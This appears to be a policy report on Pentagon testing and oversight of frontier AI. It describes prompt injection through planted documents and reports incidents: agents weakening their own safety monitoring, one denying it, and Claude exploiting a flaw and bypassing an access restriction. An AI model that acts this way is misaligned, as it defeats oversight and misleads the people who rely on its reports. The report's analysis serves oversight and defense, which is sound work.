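An enemy can also cause errors on purpose by hiding instructions in material the model will read, an attack called prompt injection. A document left for American troops to capture might contain a line telling any AI system to omit a certain unit from its summary. The model may follow that line because it receives the analyst's request and the document together as text. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because the attacker chooses the input. If each hidden instruction has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an enemy who plants 200 of them has about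 an 87% chance that at least one works. An attacker who finds one that works can then reuse it.

Agents are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, and they sometimes do things nobody authorized. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring and that one agent then denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the agents were doing internal coding work and that OpenAI did not rank the incidents among its most severe.

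Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

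Neither company was describing a military system, and both chose to publish. But they found these actions in their own testing and internal use, where they could examine what their agents had done. Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, so the Pentagon, which plans to use many agents, would have to catch such actions itself. Courtney lists seven flagship projects in Hegseth's January memo, including one to develop agents for battle management and another to put agents into office work. Hegseth also wrote there that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model does what people intend.

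### Testing the combined system

Under the Pentagon's test manual for AI, testers examine the model alone, then the model inside the larger system, and finally the whole system in military use. In the second stage, they could find faults like those in the drone boats and the Army's NGC2 network. They could also give an agent a login that should not open certain files and see whether the agent reaches them anyway. The program office then uses the test evidence to build an "assurance case", a structured argument that the system is trustworthy enough for particular uses.

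The manual is policy, not law. Courtney also found that it does not require adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as an enemy would. The Pentagon handles AI security separately from performance testing, so a model could pass its performance tests and still follow hidden instructions.

Each service also decides how much evidence it needs to approve a model. If the Air Force approves a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines, the Navy gives that approval no formal weight when adapting the model to ships' turbines. Starting again wastes time, but copying the Air Force's approval would be worse, because a turbine at sea may fail in different ways.

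Courtney proposes three levels of review. Chatbots and office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours, aids for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review, and weapons and targeting systems would go through the full process. This is a sensible way to use a small number of testers, as long as the level depends on how the military uses a model. A summarizing tool that officials cleared in 72 hours for office memos needs a new review before a targeting team gives it intelligence files.

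In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 changes to the Pentagon's test policies for weapons in general, including involving testers in acquisition strategies and getting feedback from users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Eight months later it had not acted on any of them, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees released by Senator Warren's office (2026).

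The Senate's draft of the 2026 defense act proposed a more flexible test pathway that would rely substantially on companies' own tests. Toh and Gledhill warned that it would also blur the line between developmental and operational testing. Combining the two can save time when government testers control both. Boeing ran its own tests on SBInet, and that record is a reason to doubt that companies should do more of their own testing.

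### Authorization to operate

A federal information security law makes agencies responsible for protecting their systems, and the Pentagon does this partly through authorizations to operate. Reviewers look for problems such as missing access rules, missing logs and known flaws in code. The Army's memo about NGC2 came from such a review.

The review is much less likely to show whether a model's answers are right, since a secure model can still be wrong. A code scan also can't find the weakness that lets a model follow hidden instructions, because that weakness comes from how the model responds to text.

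The 30-day rule gives officials a strong reason to authorize models faster than they usually do. Hegseth's memo called for faster "reciprocity", in which one organization accepts another's authorization. That is reasonable if both organizations use the software in the same way on similar networks. Courtney also suggests authorizing a platform such as GenAI.mil once and then adding models to it, but the models keep changing, so the Pentagon would still need to test each new one.

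The reviewers should also examine which accounts an agent can use and what each account allows. If an agent that drafts supply orders has no permission to send them, a manipulated draft cannot move supplies until a person approves it. This restriction works even when nobody can explain why the model wrote the draft, so it may be the most useful protection that authorization offers.

### Weapons review under Directive 3000.09

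Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of them before formal development and again before fielding. The exemptions include certain defenses against incoming attacks.

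This senior review should catch a plan to let a frontier model choose a drone's targets by itself. But the review depends on the department's own directive, which the department can rewrite, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

The larger gap is that the directive does not count Maven's software as an autonomous weapon when a model ranks targets and an officer approves each one, even if the officer spends 45 seconds on each. The senior review therefore does not cover the use of frontier models that has caused the most concern in the war with Iran. If officers approve nearly all the false targets that testers plant in exercises, officials should review the system as if it chose its own targets.

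### The operational test office after the cuts

Operational testing has a stronger legal basis. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals including the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun's test failures. By law, a major weapons program must complete operational testing before full-rate production, and the contractor's employees may not conduct the test.

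In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons, and he expected to save $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts, of which 106 had people in them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order cut the posts to 30, and they had recovered to 45 by January 2026. GAO published figures for individual teams:

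| Team | Posts, May 2025 | Posts, June 2025 | Posts, January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The cyber team has nearly recovered, which helps with AI security. But the land team has lost almost three-quarters of its posts, and the reorganization abolished a directorate that handled emerging technologies, as Defense News reported.

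The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, some in fields they did not know well. When the office's support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months. They said the losses made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. The officers have an interest in a larger office, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that the office had already missed. Still, so few people probably cannot examine the programs as closely as before.

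The number of programs on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some left because the services had finished testing them or canceled them. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 efforts on the fast track for prototypes and early fielding. The action officers worried that the services could use that track to avoid operational tests.

The Pentagon gave only technical comments on GAO's report. Congress had given the test office 60 days to report on how the reorganization affected its testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, well after the deadline. It was analyzing its workload in response to a congressional inquiry. The services have their own test organizations, so the cuts do not end operational testing. But those services also want the weapons, so Congress wanted an independent office to oversee their testing.

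The office's annual reports have also been among the few public sources for comparing contractors' claims with test results. By July 31, 2026, the Pentagon had removed all the unclassified ones from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. The lawmakers asked Hegseth to restore them and explain the removal.

Even a fully staffed office would have no automatic role in most purchases of frontier models, because these purchases are far smaller than a major weapons program. GAO suggested that lawmakers consider whether to require oversight of fast-track programs. Congress could also require oversight of AI that helps select targets, whatever the price, since a cheap model can contribute to as many wrong strikes as an expensive one.

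### Retesting after a model change

Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when an autonomous weapon's software changes, to check that its safety features still work. For other AI, the test manual calls for program managers to notice and respond to changes in performance. The 30-day rule sets a deadline for bringing in a new model, but Courtney found that neither Hegseth's memo nor the 2026 defense act gave the services enough detail to carry out its requirements.

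Suppose a unit uses a model to read intelligence reports. About 90% of the reports are clean, and the other 10% are degraded, meaning that they are garbled, incomplete or badly scanned. The vendor offers a replacement that makes about half as many errors overall:

| | Old model | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors on clean reports | 3% | 1% |
| Errors on degraded reports | 4% | 6% |
| Errors overall, with 10% degraded | 3.1% | 1.5% |
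| Errors overall, with 80% degraded | 3.8% | 5.0% |

Most units should accept the new model. But a unit at the front, where jamming and haste degrade 80% of its reports, would be better off with the old one. The vendor could truthfully advertise the new model's lower error rate to all of them.

A quick test would probably not reveal this. If testers use 100 typical reports, only ten will be degraded. The chance that a model with a 6% failure rate gets all ten right is 0.94 to the power of 10, or 54%. Testers need 49 degraded reports for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure:

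| Degraded reports in the test | Chance of seeing no failures |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 54% |
| 25 | 21% |
| 49 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

If the new model failed once, testers would know that it can fail, but not that it is worse than the old one, which has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 49 reports. Testers would need nearly 1,900 degraded reports for each model to reliably distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 4% one. They may need fewer if they run both models on the same reports and compare the answers one by one.

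Analysts can collect the reports and agree on the right answers before the vendor releases anything. The office can then add every failure that units report, so the test becomes harder for each new model. The office should also keep the old model available for any unit that does better with it.

### Monitoring in use and the responsible-AI office

Because the enemy and the unit's work keep changing, someone has to continue checking the model's answers in the field, and checking too few can miss a rise in errors. If a model's error rate doubles from 2% to 4%, an analyst who checks 50 answers a week will find about two errors instead of one, which could easily be chance. A team that checks 500 a week will find about 20 instead of 10 and will probably notice within a week or two.

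Monitoring an agent also means recording its actions in a log it cannot change. Given OpenAI's disclosure, a unit should not rely on an agent's own report of what it did.

It is unclear how many program managers monitor their systems as the test manual requires. In summer 2025, GAO asked ten military organizations about one use of AI each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs, and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. Ten cases are too few to represent the department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more.

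The survey was part of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 14, 2026 audit of the Pentagon's "Responsible AI" program, which puts the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI into practice. A small division within the department's AI office gives guidance, and the services and agencies do most of the work.

Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026. If those three people had to oversee all 378 reported uses directly, each would have 126. AI office officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained unfinished.

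The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Work continued during those months, and nine of the ten organizations had set up oversight bodies or begun to. But four of the ten told GAO they had run into problems that the council could have helped with.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two difficulties that are directly relevant to vendors' claims. The Marine Corps said that the program's tools were not available on classified systems. The Air Force said that it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models.

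GAO recommended that the Pentagon write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. GAO had set no completion date, and both recommendations were still open in late October.

Hegseth's January strategy also changed the meaning of "responsible" to include using models without vendors' restrictions on lawful military use. This settles a dispute about authority but does not show whether the models work.

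### What Congress required in the 2026 defense act

The defense act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18, 2025, turned several of these checks into legal duties. Courtney and the National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describe the main ones:

| Section | Requirement | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1512 | A department-wide policy on AI security and governance, covering threats such as prompt injection and tampering | Within 180 days of signing |
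| 1513 | A security framework for AI that contractors will have to follow | After the Pentagon finishes it and amends its procurement rules |
| 1532 | A ban on contractors' use of AI from companies tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in defense and intelligence contracts | Already law |
| 1533 | A team to assess AI models and write standards for performance, testing and security | Team by June 2026, standards by June 2027 |
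| 1534 | Isolated "sandbox" environments for trying out AI | Required, on a separate schedule |

Section 1533 comes closest to what a buyer of frontier models needs, because common standards would let one military service use another's test results. But the standards are due about 17 months after Hegseth announced the 30-day rule. If companies release better models every three months, the Pentagon will have adopted five or six generations of models by then.

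Section 1512 also required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, on how the Pentagon secures AI and where the gaps are, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* (2026). In July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, due to start in November, and began a review to make the program less burdensome. Congress had told the department to build the Section 1513 framework on programs like that one. Easing the burden may help small companies, but the AI rules now depend partly on a program whose requirements are under review.

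The act also responded to the cuts at the operational test office. Section 904 requires the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August argued that GAO's findings showed he was not doing so. What counts as enough is open to argument, however, and Congress could enforce its own view more directly by setting the office's funding itself.

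### Penalties for overstated AI

All of these checks can fail, and a company that knowingly misled the buyer may then face a case under the False Claims Act. The National Law Review lists conduct that could lead to one, such as overstating a model's accuracy, implying that the company validated it in conditions where it had not, and billing for "AI development" that people mostly did by hand. A company would also be at risk if it described a licensed commercial model as purpose-built and billed for work it never did.

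Under the act, a company that loses pays three times the government's loss, plus a further penalty for each false claim. If the contract in the earlier bid example cost the government $200 million and the product was worth half that, triple damages would be $300 million. Overstating in that example was unprofitable if the expected penalty exceeded $8 million, so the government could remove the incentive by winning such a case against fewer than 3% of the companies that won by overstating. Deterrence is therefore limited more by the chance of proving a case than by the size of the penalty.

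A court would first have to decide whether the claim was false, which is hard when an accuracy figure holds only for the images the company tested. The government or the whistleblower must then show that the company made the claim knowingly and that the falsehood was material, meaning important to the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that if the government pays in full while knowing that a company has broken a requirement, this is very strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An official who waives a test and pays anyway may therefore give the company a defense. The "best efforts" terms of research contracts and the state secrets privilege, both of which came up in Schwartz's suit against TRW, are further obstacles.

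No judgment or settlement under the False Claims Act over the accuracy of a military AI product appears to be public. The National Law Review describes the Justice Department's enforcement on AI as active and growing, but it names no decided case. The closest successful cases concern cybersecurity. In March 2025 the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that included reporting a false security score. It had reported 104 out of 110, and a consultant later calculated −142. That case was easier to prove than most AI cases would be, because the Pentagon had published a scoring method.

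Regulators have had more success outside defense. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed its purchases when workers in the Philippines did much of the work. Securities law matters to defense start-ups because they often show investors the same demonstrations they show the military.

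The Federal Trade Commission has brought consumer protection cases over claims about AI performance. Workado advertised that its software for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate, but the commission alleged in 2025 that an independent test had found it 53% accurate on general text. The company had trained the model on academic writing. The commission also accused Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well they detect weapons and ignore harmless items. A 2024 settlement let some schools cancel their contracts. The Pentagon can write refunds or a right to cancel into its own contracts, and these remedies are useful even when the seller was merely overoptimistic.

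Inspectors general can investigate before anyone sues. The Pentagon's inspector general can demand a contractor's records and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but cannot force the department to accept a recommendation. After the audit of its goggle, for example, the Army rejected a general policy on pass marks. The office's independence has also come under strain. In January 2025 President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge ruled that September that the firings were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

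Much of the evidence of deliberate overstatement has to come from employees, who see the tests that a company leaves out of its reports. Federal law forbids defense contractors from punishing employees who report serious misconduct on a contract to an inspector general or Congress, among others. Under the False Claims Act, a successful whistleblower normally receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. These laws help less when an engineer's evidence is classified, or when the engineer remembers a failed test but has no record of it. If the contract required the company to keep the results of every test run, along with the version of the model that produced them, investigators could check the engineer's account against those records.
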